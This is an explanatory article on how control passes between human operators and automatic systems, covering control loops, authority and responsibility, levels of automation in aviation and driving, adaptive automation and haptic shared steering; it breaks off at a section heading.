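# Agency as effective control in engineering: how control passes between human operators and automatic systems

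## What engineers mean by control, authority and responsibility

In control engineering and human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines), agency means effective control. The agent in charge of a car, an aircraft or a power plant at a given moment is the person or automatic system that perceives the situation, chooses an action and can put it into effect. A person and a system can also divide this role, or pass it back and forth many times in one journey. Engineers need exact terms for these arrangements because accidents have happened while two parties had different ideas about who was in control.

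### The control loop

Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, define control as having enough influence on a situation to make it develop or stay the way the agent prefers. Control is stronger than influence because the effect has to pass some threshold. For example, a passenger who shouts a warning influences the drive, but the driver controls it. An agent may keep some influence but lose control if another party influences the situation more strongly. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, add that the outcome must not be a foregone conclusion, as a sunrise is.

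Control normally runs in a loop of perceiving, choosing and acting. A thermostat, for example, measures the room temperature *y*, compares it with the wanted temperature *r*, and sets the heating power *u* accordingly. In the simplest version, *u* = *K*(*r* − *y*), where *K* sets how strongly the heater responds to the error *r* − *y*. If someone opens a window, *y* falls, the error grows and the heating rises. Engineers call this loop closed because the result of each action affects the next measurement.

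Without the measurement, the loop is open. The heater can still follow a plan, such as full power from six until eight, but *u* no longer depends on *y*, so the heater does not respond to the open window. A driver who looks down at a phone is in the same position. The driver is still acting, by holding the wheel at the last chosen angle, but will not respond to a gust of wind or a bend in the road until looking up. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 28 metres every second. Human-factors researchers say that an operator is "out of the loop" when parts of the loop are missing or too weakly active for that person to exert control.

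The everyday phrase "in the loop" blurs the difference between being informed and having control. As *Humanwashing* (2026) points out, a friend who keeps somebody in the loop is passing on news, and a person can be in that kind of information loop without being able to change anything. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI in energy systems, offers a more useful test, which is to find where the loop's output becomes a commitment or an action with no human in between. When a system only advises on tomorrow's power generation, every cycle goes through a person, and the loop runs at human pace, over hours or days. When it reschedules generation during the day, a person approves the changes at checkpoints minutes or hours apart. For voltage control, which runs in seconds to minutes, the person sets limits, checks occasionally and receives an alert when the system goes outside them. All three arrangements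 have a human in the loop, but the human has very different amounts of control in each.

### Who counts as the agent

For engineers, the agent in charge is the party that actually closes the control loop. Philosophers usually require more of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception, on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and a standard theory, which explains such action by mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers also accept a "minimal agency" without mental representations, which is closer to the engineering usage. Chin and colleagues take a fully functional view, on which a company or an AI system can count as an entity in control if it shows enough goal-directed behaviour, whether or not it is conscious.

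Control theorists do not all use "agency" in the same way, however. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) reserve the word for the authority to change the controller itself while it is running, including its parameters, its choice of control strategy, the connections between its modules, or its goals. A system that generates its own control inputs under a fixed law is, in their terms, autonomous but not agentic. An autopilot that holds altitude by a fixed formula would therefore have no agency, even though it is controlling the aircraft's altitude.

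Agency as effective control concerns who is steering now, which is what matters when control passes between a person and a machine. Eslami and Yu's definition instead concerns how far a machine can change the way it steers, which is useful for software agents that choose their own tools and plans. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes agency as increasing when control loops nest and interact, with no single point at which a clever controller becomes an agent.

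### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Frank Flemisch, the first author of the 2024 chapter, and his colleagues developed a vocabulary based on four terms while designing highly automated cars.

*Ability* is having the means or skill to perceive, select an adequate action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, tools and staff, so even a superb driver may lack ability with only half a second to react. *Authority* is what an actor is allowed to do, which the system's designers usually settle in advance. *Control* is actually influencing the situation. Ability and authority don't guarantee control, because a driver who has both can still fail to act. People assign *responsibility* in advance to motivate an actor, and use it afterwards to judge the actor when something has gone wrong. The responsibility an operator feels may differ from what a court finds.

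There are two kinds of authority. Control authority is permission to exert a given share of control, and change authority is permission to alter how control is shared. A car's lane-keeping system may have the control authority to steer on a motorway but lack the change authority to switch itself on, so it can only suggest that the driver activate it.

A rule of consistency ties the terms together. The portion of a task for which an actor bears responsibility should be no larger than the portion over which the actor has authority, and that in turn should be no larger than the portion the actor is able to handle:

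responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Breaking the left-hand side unfairly blames people for what they were not permitted to influence, and breaking the right-hand side is unsafe because it lets people steer who are unable to. In the extreme case, an automatic system does the whole task while the human operator keeps all the responsibility, and something close to this occurs in practice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how designers keep a person in the loop to handle unexpected events, even ones the person may be unable to handle. Such operators become "moral crumple zones" that, like the front of a car in a collision, absorb the legal and moral impact when the system fails.

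The rule has also been applied beyond cars. *Meaningful human control* (2021) makes it one of four properties for AI systems in general, requiring that a person's responsibility be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to software that writes software, as aligning accountability with actual control, but calls the supporting evidence only "directional". Part of that evidence is an interview study with 103 Tesla users, so support for the rule in software still comes largely from driving.

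Drunk driving seems to be an exception to the rule. A drunk driver who causes a crash had too little ability to steer at that moment, yet most people hold the driver fully responsible. Drawing on the philosophy of free will, Flemisch and colleagues answer that the driver chose to drink knowing they would drive home later, and had both ability and authority when making that choice. The rule therefore also needs to cover the decisions that led to a crash, including those of the designers who fixed the division of authority years earlier. If it applied only to the last seconds before the crash, it would excuse too much.

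Conversely, ability and authority together can create a responsibility that nobody assigned. People often blame someone who was able and free to help but stood by.

### A scale from manual to automatic

Flemisch's group draws these relations on a horizontal scale that runs from full human control to full machine control. The scale passes through assisted driving, where the human has most of the control, then a middle region with roughly equal shares, and then highly automated driving, where the machine has most of the control.

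Bars above and below the scale show which divisions of control the human and the machine can each handle. In the group's first example, the human can handle every division, but the machine needs at least 20% of the control to come from the human. The human's share can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%. In the second example, a difficult driving environment, the human also needs substantial help, so the human's share can only be between 20% and 40%.

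| Human share | Machine share | Machine needs at least 20% from the human | Difficult environment: human needs much help too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | possible | not possible |
| 70% | 30% | possible | not possible |
| 40% | 60% | possible | possible |
| 20% | 80% | possible | possible |
| 0% | 100% | not possible | not possible |

It is hard to say what 20% of driving would be a percentage of, so the numbers are probably best read as an ordering. They do show that ability depends on the situation. Fog or a failing sensor can shrink the machine's bar in the middle of a drive.

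Designers rarely authorise every division of control that the abilities of human and machine allow. They choose a few narrow regions, each corresponding to a level of automation (a named division of work between human and machine), and only one is active at a time. Arrows show change authority. A solid arrow means that a party may move control along the scale, and a dashed arrow means that it may only propose a move. In normal driving, the group gives the driver solid arrows in both directions and the machine a dashed one. In an emergency that leaves the driver no time to react, the machine gets a solid arrow towards more automation. The driver keeps the authority to take control back, despite having too little ability at that moment to use it well. This breaks the consistency rule, but the group knowingly accepted the breach because the law at the time required that a driver could always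 override the machine.

Two further markers, a "C" and an "R", show where control is supposed to lie and how responsibility is divided. The group distinguishes notional control, the division that the display or the agreement indicates, from actual control, the division that an objective observer would find. Actual shares should add up to 100%. If the driver believes that the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering, there is a deficit, and nobody may be steering. If both act as though they were in charge, there is a surplus, and their steering inputs conflict. The group regards a deficit as more dangerous, since a surplus is relatively easy to resolve by giving the driver more control.

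### Sharing, trading and supervising

Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer whose work on undersea robots shaped this vocabulary, and William Verplank distinguished between sharing and trading control. As *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) reports it, a human and a computer share control when both are active at the same time, and trade control when they are active at different times.

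Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes several forms of sharing control. The machine may extend what a person can do, as power steering does, or relieve the person of effort, as a lane-keeping system does by adding a little torque to the driver's steering. The two may also split a task, with the driver steering while the computer holds the speed. Inagaki illustrates trading control with the example of an airliner. Pilots usually control both the lateral and the vertical path at take-off. They may give only the vertical path to the automation during the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back during the descent.

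The climb shows that whether control is called traded or shared depends on how finely the task is divided. Taken separately, each of the two functions has either passed to the other party or stayed where it was, which is a matter of trading. Taken as one task, flying the aircraft is shared at that moment. Abbink and colleagues found no single definition of shared control in use across fields and proposed a stricter one, under which human and robot must interact at the same time in one cycle of perception and action, on a task that either could do alone in ideal circumstances. This definition excludes trading, and also simple warning systems, which support only perception.

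Supervisory control adds a second loop around the first. A computer runs the fast inner loop, measuring and correcting by itself, while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. William Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967 for remote robots, which would need to achieve only some goals independently while a supervisor set the intermediate ones. A text on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Supervision becomes trading when the supervisor intervenes and takes back the inner loop.

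### One exchange, worked through

The first officer of an airliner is flying while the captain watches. Both have the ability to fly. The first officer holds control authority for the moment and is exerting control. The captain holds change authority because, as the senior pilot, the captain may take over at any time. The first officer bears heavy responsibility for the flying, but the captain will usually have to answer as well if the less experienced first officer causes an accident.

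When the captain says "I take control", the captain uses change authority to transfer notional control. The first officer's reply, "You have it", confirms that both pilots now have the same understanding of who is flying, which the captain could not establish alone. Actual control passes when the first officer lets go of the controls and the captain takes hold of them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a stricter version for flight training. In its *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), the instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first phrase and looks to check that the student has them. When control returns to the instructor, the student keeps flying until the instructor has claimed the controls aloud, which guards against a deficit. The guidance also covers the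 surplus. An instructor who leaves an anxious student on the controls may lack "full and effective control", because frightened students can be remarkably strong. The FAA also warns instructors not to exceed their own ability to perceive a problem, decide and physically react, which divides ability into the steps of the loop.

Crews do not always hand over control clearly. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. When the aircraft was already stalling, the pilot who was not flying said "controls to the left" and took priority, which disables the other sidestick. The other pilot took priority back almost at once, and neither made the proper callout. The stall had begun for other reasons, but from then on it was unclear which pilot was supposed to recover the aircraft.

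If an autopilot takes the first officer's place, it has control authority, while engaged, over the functions the crew has given it, and it has ability within its design limits. The captain has the change authority to engage or disengage it at will, whereas the autopilot can give up control but cannot take it. Responsibility stays with people, with the manufacturer roughly responsible for correct behaviour and the crew for correct use.

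When control passes between a pilot and an autopilot, signals replace the spoken words. Under the US rule for large aircraft, the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, each pilot must have a quick disengagement control on the control wheel, and a distinct light and sound must follow whenever the autopilot disengages. The system must also show its current mode by some means other than the position of the selector switch. This makes sense in the terms above, because the switch shows what the pilot asked for, which is only notional control.

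A handover from an autopilot to a pilot can happen without a reply. When the autopilot of flight 447 disconnected, the pilot flying said "I have the controls", as training prescribes. A colleague could hear this, but the autopilot had already disconnected, and no answer was needed for it to do so. Pilots also take the controls without first disengaging the autopilot. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006), from the aviation trade press, reports that crews learn to have only one pilot, human or automatic, flying at a time, but that in every case that investigators examined, pilots had grabbed the controls against an engaged autopilot. One such incident caused a 2.3-g pitch upset and injured four people in the cabin. The eCFR now requires that an autopilot create no hazard when the crew applies force against it.

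The experimental vehicles of Flemisch's group give up control only when there are clear signs that the driver has taken it: hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a lower level of automation.

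## Dividing a task between human and machine

Before control can pass between a driver and a car, someone has to decide which parts of the driving each may do. Engineers call this decision function allocation. A team designing a car that can change lanes, for example, lists the functions the manoeuvre needs, such as watching the traffic behind, choosing a gap and turning the wheel, and gives each one to the driver or the car. Inagaki describes three older rules for this: give each function to whichever party is better at it, automate everything possible, or choose the cheapest arrangement.

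### Fitts's list and the older rules

The rule of comparing human and machine goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. The report lists eleven abilities. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce and defend this list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

| Humans were better at | Machines were better at |
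|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
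| Reasoning inductively, from cases to general rules | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list recommends automating the functions on the right and leaving those on the left to people. Fitts and his nine co-authors qualified this, writing that they could not foresee what machines would be able to do, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. By 1962 Fitts had called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

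Under the second rule, leftover allocation, designers automate whatever technology allows and people get the remainder, which may not make a sensible job. If a car can steer and hold its speed but cannot read temporary roadworks signs, the driver's job becomes watching for those signs. Economic allocation gives a function to a person whenever automating it would cost more than hiring someone. Inagaki objects that neither rule takes account of human characteristics, and that operators may be unsure whether they or the automation are responsible for a function.

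All three rules permanently assign each function to one party. However, people get tired, and a pilot who is better than the computer at some function may not be better at it under time pressure. In Inagaki's example, an airliner's crew and its automation trade control of the lateral and vertical paths. A fixed division allows only four designs: the pilots always control both paths, the automation always controls both, or each always controls one, which can be arranged in two ways. None of these is practical, because the crew and the automation could not trade control during the flight.

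### Ten levels between manual and automatic

Assigning each function wholly to a person or a machine also leaves out the many cases in which a computer suggests an action and a person decides whether to take it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale for such cases. Sheridan later simplified the scale as follows.

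| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
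| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for effective control. If an operator has stopped paying attention and does not respond, the machine takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Inagaki holds that the human keeps final authority only up to level 5.

Two aircraft systems illustrate the difference. When a mid-air collision threatens, an airliner's collision avoidance system gives the pilots an instruction, such as "climb, climb, climb", which they should begin to follow within five seconds. They may disregard it if they are sure it is wrong, so Inagaki puts the system at level 4. Some combat aircraft have a level 6 system, which warns the pilot of an approaching collision with the ground and pulls up by itself if the pilot does not react.

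### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage has its own level of automation, because a single level cannot describe a system that gathers information by itself but leaves every decision to a person. The stages are the steps of the control loop, with perceiving split into acquiring and analysing information.

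Automation at the acquisition stage can include withholding information. If an engine catches fire during take-off, an aircraft may delay the fire bell until it has climbed to about 400 feet, so that the noise does not disturb the pilots at a critical moment. Automated analysis can produce an arc on a navigation display that shows where a descent should begin. The collision avoidance system selects a decision automatically but cannot move the aircraft.

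A committee of the US National Research Council used the four stages to divide the work of air traffic control. It recommended that acquiring and analysing information be highly automated, since radar and computers already did much of this. Human controllers would make the decisions, with help from some decision aids then in development. Pilots would carry out the decisions, largely through their autopilots.

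Automating the last stage can also help a human decision take effect. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded to a terrain warning with maximum thrust. They had forgotten to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brakes could have prevented the crash. The pilots would still have made the decision to climb.

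### The six driving levels

The best-known levels today are those for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued them in 2014 in a document called J3016. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| SAE level | Name | Who does what while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary help |
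| 1 | Driver assistance | The car either steers or controls speed; the driver does the rest |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The car steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The car drives within set limits; the driver must take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The car drives within set limits and does not rely on a human to take over |
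| 5 | Full driving automation | As Level 4, but without the limits |

Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks automation by who decides on an action. SAE's levels rank it by who performs the whole task of driving and who has to step in when something goes wrong, so the two sets of numbers do not correspond. An SAE level also applies to the feature in use, not the car, so a car may change levels several times in one journey. Emergency braking does not count towards any level because it acts only for a moment.

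SAE defines the levels by the roles that the design expects of the driver and the system, regardless of what either is actually doing. The level therefore gives only the intended division of control. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. In October 2025, a car in assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down lorry on a Chinese expressway and killed a family of three, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car had failed to detect the lorry. The driver was supposed to be supervising, but neither the driver nor the car was responding to the lorry.

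### One lane change at several levels

Suppose a car is following a lorry at 80 km/h on a motorway, and faster traffic is coming up in the next lane. The table shows how the work of overtaking might be divided.

| Arrangement | Who perceives | Who decides | Who acts | Who may veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 with a blind-spot warning | Driver, helped by the car | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Level 1 with adaptive cruise control | Driver; the car also measures the gap ahead | Driver | Driver steers, car adjusts speed | Driver |
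| Level 2, driver requests the change | Both | Driver decides to overtake, car picks the moment | Car | Driver |
| Level 2, car starts the change | Both | Car | Car | Driver |
| Level 3 | Car | Car | Car | Driver, who may not be looking |
| Level 4 robotaxi | Car | Car | Car | Perhaps nobody in the car |

The two Level 2 arrangements have the same SAE level but differ in who decides. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a car that waits for the driver's approval before changing lanes is at level 5. A car that announces the lane change and gives the driver a few seconds to cancel it is at level 6, and one that starts changing lanes without warning is at level 7.

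This difference now matters legally. United Nations rules agreed in January 2026 allow Level 2 systems to begin a lane change or an overtaking manoeuvre in some situations without separate approval, according to the Hungarian news report *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (Vezess, 2026). The rules also allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The driver remains responsible even if a manoeuvre that the system started causes a crash.

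The driver's veto is useful only if there is enough time to use it. Suppose a car overtakes at 80 km/h while another approaches in the next lane at 130 km/h. The gap between them shrinks by about 14 metres per second, so a car 60 metres back arrives in a little over four seconds. In that time the driver has to notice that the car is moving across, check the mirror, judge the other vehicle's speed and cancel the manoeuvre. At Level 3 the driver may be reading when the manoeuvre begins, and so may be unable to stop it in time despite having the authority to do so.

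### Whether levels are a useful concept

Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this way of dividing work. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), they argue that such lists are based on the assumption that a machine can replace a person without changing the function. In practice, automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so relying on a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses.

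For example, a driver who lets the car steer through a lane change loses one job but gains others. The driver has to work out what the car has detected, guess whether it is about to change lanes and decide whether to cancel. The designers did not have these jobs on their original list of functions, because none of them existed until the steering was automated.

Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of asking who does what. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that this requires letting users see what the machine is doing and will do next, and redirect it easily. A car might show which gap it has chosen before it moves, and let the driver refuse that gap without switching the whole system off.

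The criticism also extends to the aims of Fitts's programme. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), its remedies of training, design and automation were partly meant to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them. A single scale from manual to automatic also wrongly suggests that people lose control whenever a machine does more. Power steering, for example, does more of the work but leaves the driver with as much control as before.

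Parasuraman and his colleagues acknowledge in the abstract of their 2000 paper that automation changes human activity and can impose new demands for coordination. Researchers still dispute whether levels of automation help anyone predict those changes. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real operations. This is a serious weakness in a design tool, since designers want to know how people will cope before they build the system.

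De Winter and Dodou defend the older approach. They point out that the 1951 report had already warned against assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines failed, and had predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill. In their view, Fitts's list is best understood as a theory of how engineers have divided work, with machines doing the routine parts and people left with diagnosis and planning. They also argue that the rival theories of human-machine cooperation are hard to test and do not help a designer decide whether to automate a given function.

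That last point is a good one, because a team building a car still has to decide whether the car may change lanes without asking, and a commitment to good cooperation does not settle that. De Winter and Dodou's case for the list itself is weaker. Critics had long noted that once engineers can describe a human function exactly, they can usually build a machine to do it better, so comparing humans with machines in this way tends to remove the human altogether. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes human abilities that nobody can describe mechanically. But they concede that by 2011 computers had begun to reason inductively and, in some conditions, to recognise faces better than people. Humans now have the advantage in even fewer of the abilities on the list.

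Levels of automation let engineers state alternatives precisely enough to compare them. In one simulation that Inagaki reports, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki examined how operators and automation might together shut off a coolant flow after a pipe failure in a nuclear power plant. The best level depended on the measure used. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time, while level 7 was best for the operator's mental workload.

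The SAE levels also serve as a common vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits the levels with giving engineers shared terms and describes how the standard later expanded to recognise human roles. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that the levels influence which cars people buy, and that manufacturers and policymakers use them to communicate. They also found that the levels are often unclear to their users and omit topics that matter to those users, but that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

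Regulators still base rules on the levels. In 2026 China issued one mandatory standard for Level 2 and another for Levels 3 and 4, and City News Service reports that manufacturers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. Regulators can use a level to assign legal duties even if it doesn't predict how well a driver will cope.

### Changing the division during operation

Dissatisfaction with Fitts's list also led researchers to let the division of work change while a system is running. In 1974, a project at the University of Illinois began to study artificial intelligence for US Air Force cockpits. The researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted. As Inagaki recounts, William Rouse and his colleagues then asked why a function should belong to only one party when either could perform it acceptably.

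Inagaki calls a change in the division of a task "adaptive" only if it follows some criterion for improving performance or safety or for adjusting the operator's workload. In one example, a crew have prepared an automatic landing when strong winds force them to use the opposite runway, which lacks the necessary equipment. They switch off the autopilot and fly by hand, in mountainous country and under time pressure. This change is dynamic but not adaptive, since the crew took over only because the automation could not continue.

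Researchers often use a second pair of terms for who holds change authority, the authority to change the division of work. In *adaptable* automation, the human changes the division, as when a driver switches on lane-keeping. In *adaptive* automation, in this narrower sense, the machine changes it, as when it takes over a task because the operator seems overloaded. A machine that may only propose a change falls between the two. This is level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, applied to the division of work itself.

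One argument for letting the human decide when to change who does what is that the computer may decide wrongly, so operators would have to monitor its decisions on top of their other work. Rouse argued in 1988 for leaving the decision to the computer, because people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Anyone with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one. Early laboratory experiments gave some support to each side, and changes made by the machine worked better when workload rose abruptly.

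In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) define each level of automation by the set of actions the machine may take. This makes the levels precise enough for a computer to check. A system that may only warn the driver has a smaller set than one that may also brake. Each level therefore specifies the machine's control authority, and the designer has to determine whether the set is large enough to keep the car safe.

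The first step is to simulate a driver using ACT-R, a model of human thought that simulates perception, decision and action in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm presents the simulated driver with different distances to the car in front and condenses the responses into a simpler model. In the paper's example, the simpler model has 13 states, each with one transition for each of four distances, making 52 transitions in total.

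The next step is to treat driving as a game. The machine chooses among its permitted actions but cannot control the driver, the car in front or sensor errors. It has a winning strategy if it can avoid every unsafe state however the driver and the car in front behave and whatever sensor errors occur. If no such strategy exists, the designers can permit more actions or refine the model of the driver.

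In the case study, a driver follows another car. The system monitors the time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind another, has a headway of 2 seconds. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 6 seconds. In nominal mode, the system accepts the driver's choice of acceleration. At low risk it gives a hint, and at high risk it overrides the driver and brakes.

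The software found a strategy that kept the following car from hitting the one in front. However, the published extract from the simulation does not entirely match the description. In two rows marked as nominal, the driver chose accelerations of −2 and 0, but the car applied +1 both times. Hajnorouzi and colleagues have not yet compared different levels, used the procedure for refining the driver model, or tested the system with real people.

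The guarantee holds only for drivers who behave like the learned model, and the simulated driver keeps the same habits even though the car can brake for it. Real drivers might follow more closely once they came to rely on the braking. This is the kind of adaptation Dekker and Woods had in mind, and a larger set of permitted actions could make it stronger.

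## Controlling together at the same moment

Changing the level of automation moves control in steps. When a driver and a car share control, both stay active on the same task, and each one's share of control can change without anyone switching a system on or off. Supporters hope this will spare drivers abrupt handoffs. Whether it does depends largely on what happens when the driver and the car disagree.

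### Extending, relieving and splitting

The three forms of sharing that Inagaki describes differ in how far the two parties can come into conflict. Power steering, an example of *extension*, does not choose a path, so it cannot pull the car away from the driver's chosen path. A human can also extend an automatic system's control. In some aircraft, a pilot who is dissatisfied with the autopilot's manoeuvre can add force to the controls. In *partitioning*, the two parties work different controls, as when cruise control holds the speed while the driver steers, though the driver may still dislike that speed.

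Conflict is most direct in *relief*. With lane-keeping torque, for example, the driver and the automation each have a target steering angle, and the car can follow only one. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020) concentrate on this case in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a review of more than 200 publications.

### Blending two commands

The simplest way to combine two steering commands is a weighted average:

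*u* = *a*·*u*ₕ + (1 − *a*)·*u*ₘ

Here *u*ₕ is the human's command, *u*ₘ is the machine's, and *u* is the command that the car carries out. The weight *a* ranges from 0, where the machine steers alone, to 1, where the human does. With *a* at 0.5, if the driver steers 4 degrees left and the machine steers 2 degrees left, the car steers 3 degrees left. This works well enough when the two commands are similar.

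Now suppose an obstacle lies ahead with room to pass on either side. The driver steers 10 degrees left and the machine steers 10 degrees right. If left is negative, the formula gives *u* = 10 − 20*a*.

| Driver's weight *a* | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Steers 10° left |
| 0.8 | Steers 6° left |
| 0.5 | Goes straight into the obstacle |
| 0.2 | Steers 6° right |
| 0 | Steers 10° right |

If the car needs at least 6 degrees of steering to clear the obstacle, it crashes at every weight between 0.2 and 0.8, although the driver or the machine alone would have avoided the crash. Changing the weight helps only if it gives one of them nearly all the control.

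A driver and an automatic system can work against each other when they share the wheel without having agreed which way to go. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) describes shared control as cooperation at the control layer, which deals with immediate movements. Its example is two people carrying a table, who also have to cooperate at a tactical layer, where they choose manoeuvres, and a strategic layer, where they decide where the table is going. If they have not agreed which side of a pillar to pass, they will pull against each other even if they share the weight evenly.

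One remedy is therefore to choose a side before blending the human's and the machine's commands. Some researchers also replace the average with a joint probability distribution over what the human and the machine might do. Unlike a single average, a distribution can have one peak on the left and another on the right, with almost no probability between them.

### What sets the weight

Designers can fix *a* in advance or let it vary. Wang and colleagues describe a scheme by Jiang and Astolfi that classifies situations as safe, dangerous or intermediate. The human has full control in safe situations, the controller takes over in dangerous ones, and a preset blend of the two applies in intermediate ones.

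Sentouh and colleagues base the weight on the driver's state, such as distraction or drowsiness, and use an exponential curve so the weight changes smoothly when the monitor's reading jumps. The review prints the curve as 1/(1 − *e*ˣ), which never gives a value between 0 and 1, unlike the usual S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + *e*ˣ).

Nguyen and colleagues instead scale the system's torque according to the driver's activity. Drivers need the most help when they have very little to do or far too much, and the least in between, so a graph of torque against workload is U-shaped.

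Since 2011, researchers have also treated the driver and the controller as players in a game. Each chooses the steering that minimises its own cost, which depends partly on what the other does. In a Nash equilibrium, both act at once and neither could lower its cost by changing its own steering alone. The two can end up working against each other, with the machine correcting what it treats as the driver's error while the driver corrects for the machine. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one party leads and the other responds. In the cooperative version, the two minimise a joint cost that accounts for both desired paths.

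Most of these methods need an estimate of the driver's state or where the driver is trying to go. Wang and colleagues warn that cooperation can fail when the estimate is wrong. They add that the most popular driver models assume the desired path is known exactly, which is often untrue on a real road.

### Haptic shared control

Engineers can blend the commands in a computer between the steering wheel and the road wheels. This leaves the driver unsure how the car will respond. In the obstacle example, the driver would turn the steering wheel 10 degrees left and the car would go straight on.

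In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the driver's and the machine's steering inputs are combined at the steering wheel. A motor applies torque to the wheel the driver is holding, which stays directly linked to the road wheels, so the driver can feel where the machine is steering. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) note in *Haptic shared control* that design guidelines generally call for continuous communication between human and automation, with the human keeping final authority.

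The process starts when the machine calculates a target angle, θₘ. The motor then pulls the wheel towards that angle like a spring, so the torque grows with the distance from the target. The stiffness of the spring, *K*ₘ, sets how hard the motor pulls for each degree of error. The driver's arms act like a second spring, with stiffness *K*ₕ, pulling towards the driver's own target θₕ. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the driver and the machine in this way, adding damping and inertia. If those and the forces from the road are left out, the wheel comes to rest at the angle θ where the two torques cancel:

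*K*ₕ(θₕ − θ) + *K*ₘ(θₘ − θ) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*K*ₕθₕ + *K*ₘθₘ) / (*K*ₕ + *K*ₘ)

This is the blending formula with *a* = *K*ₕ/(*K*ₕ + *K*ₘ), so haptic sharing still averages the two commands. If the human and the machine are equally stiff and try to turn the wheel 10 degrees in opposite directions, the wheel stays in the middle and the car hits the obstacle.

Here, though, the driver feels the machine pulling to the right and can respond. Gripping harder and tensing the arms raises *K*ₕ and so raises *a*. When *K*ₕ is four times the machine's stiffness, *a* reaches 0.8 and the wheel settles 6 degrees to the left, just enough to clear the obstacle. Relaxing lowers *a* and lets the machine steer. Wang and colleagues report experiments by Pick and Cole in which drivers' arms became stiffer both when the drivers resisted a steady torque and when they tensed opposing muscles.

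The machine's stiffness sets its control authority. A very soft motor gives little help, but if the motor is very stiff, the driver nominally has final authority and is too weak to override it.

### An experiment with hidden obstacles

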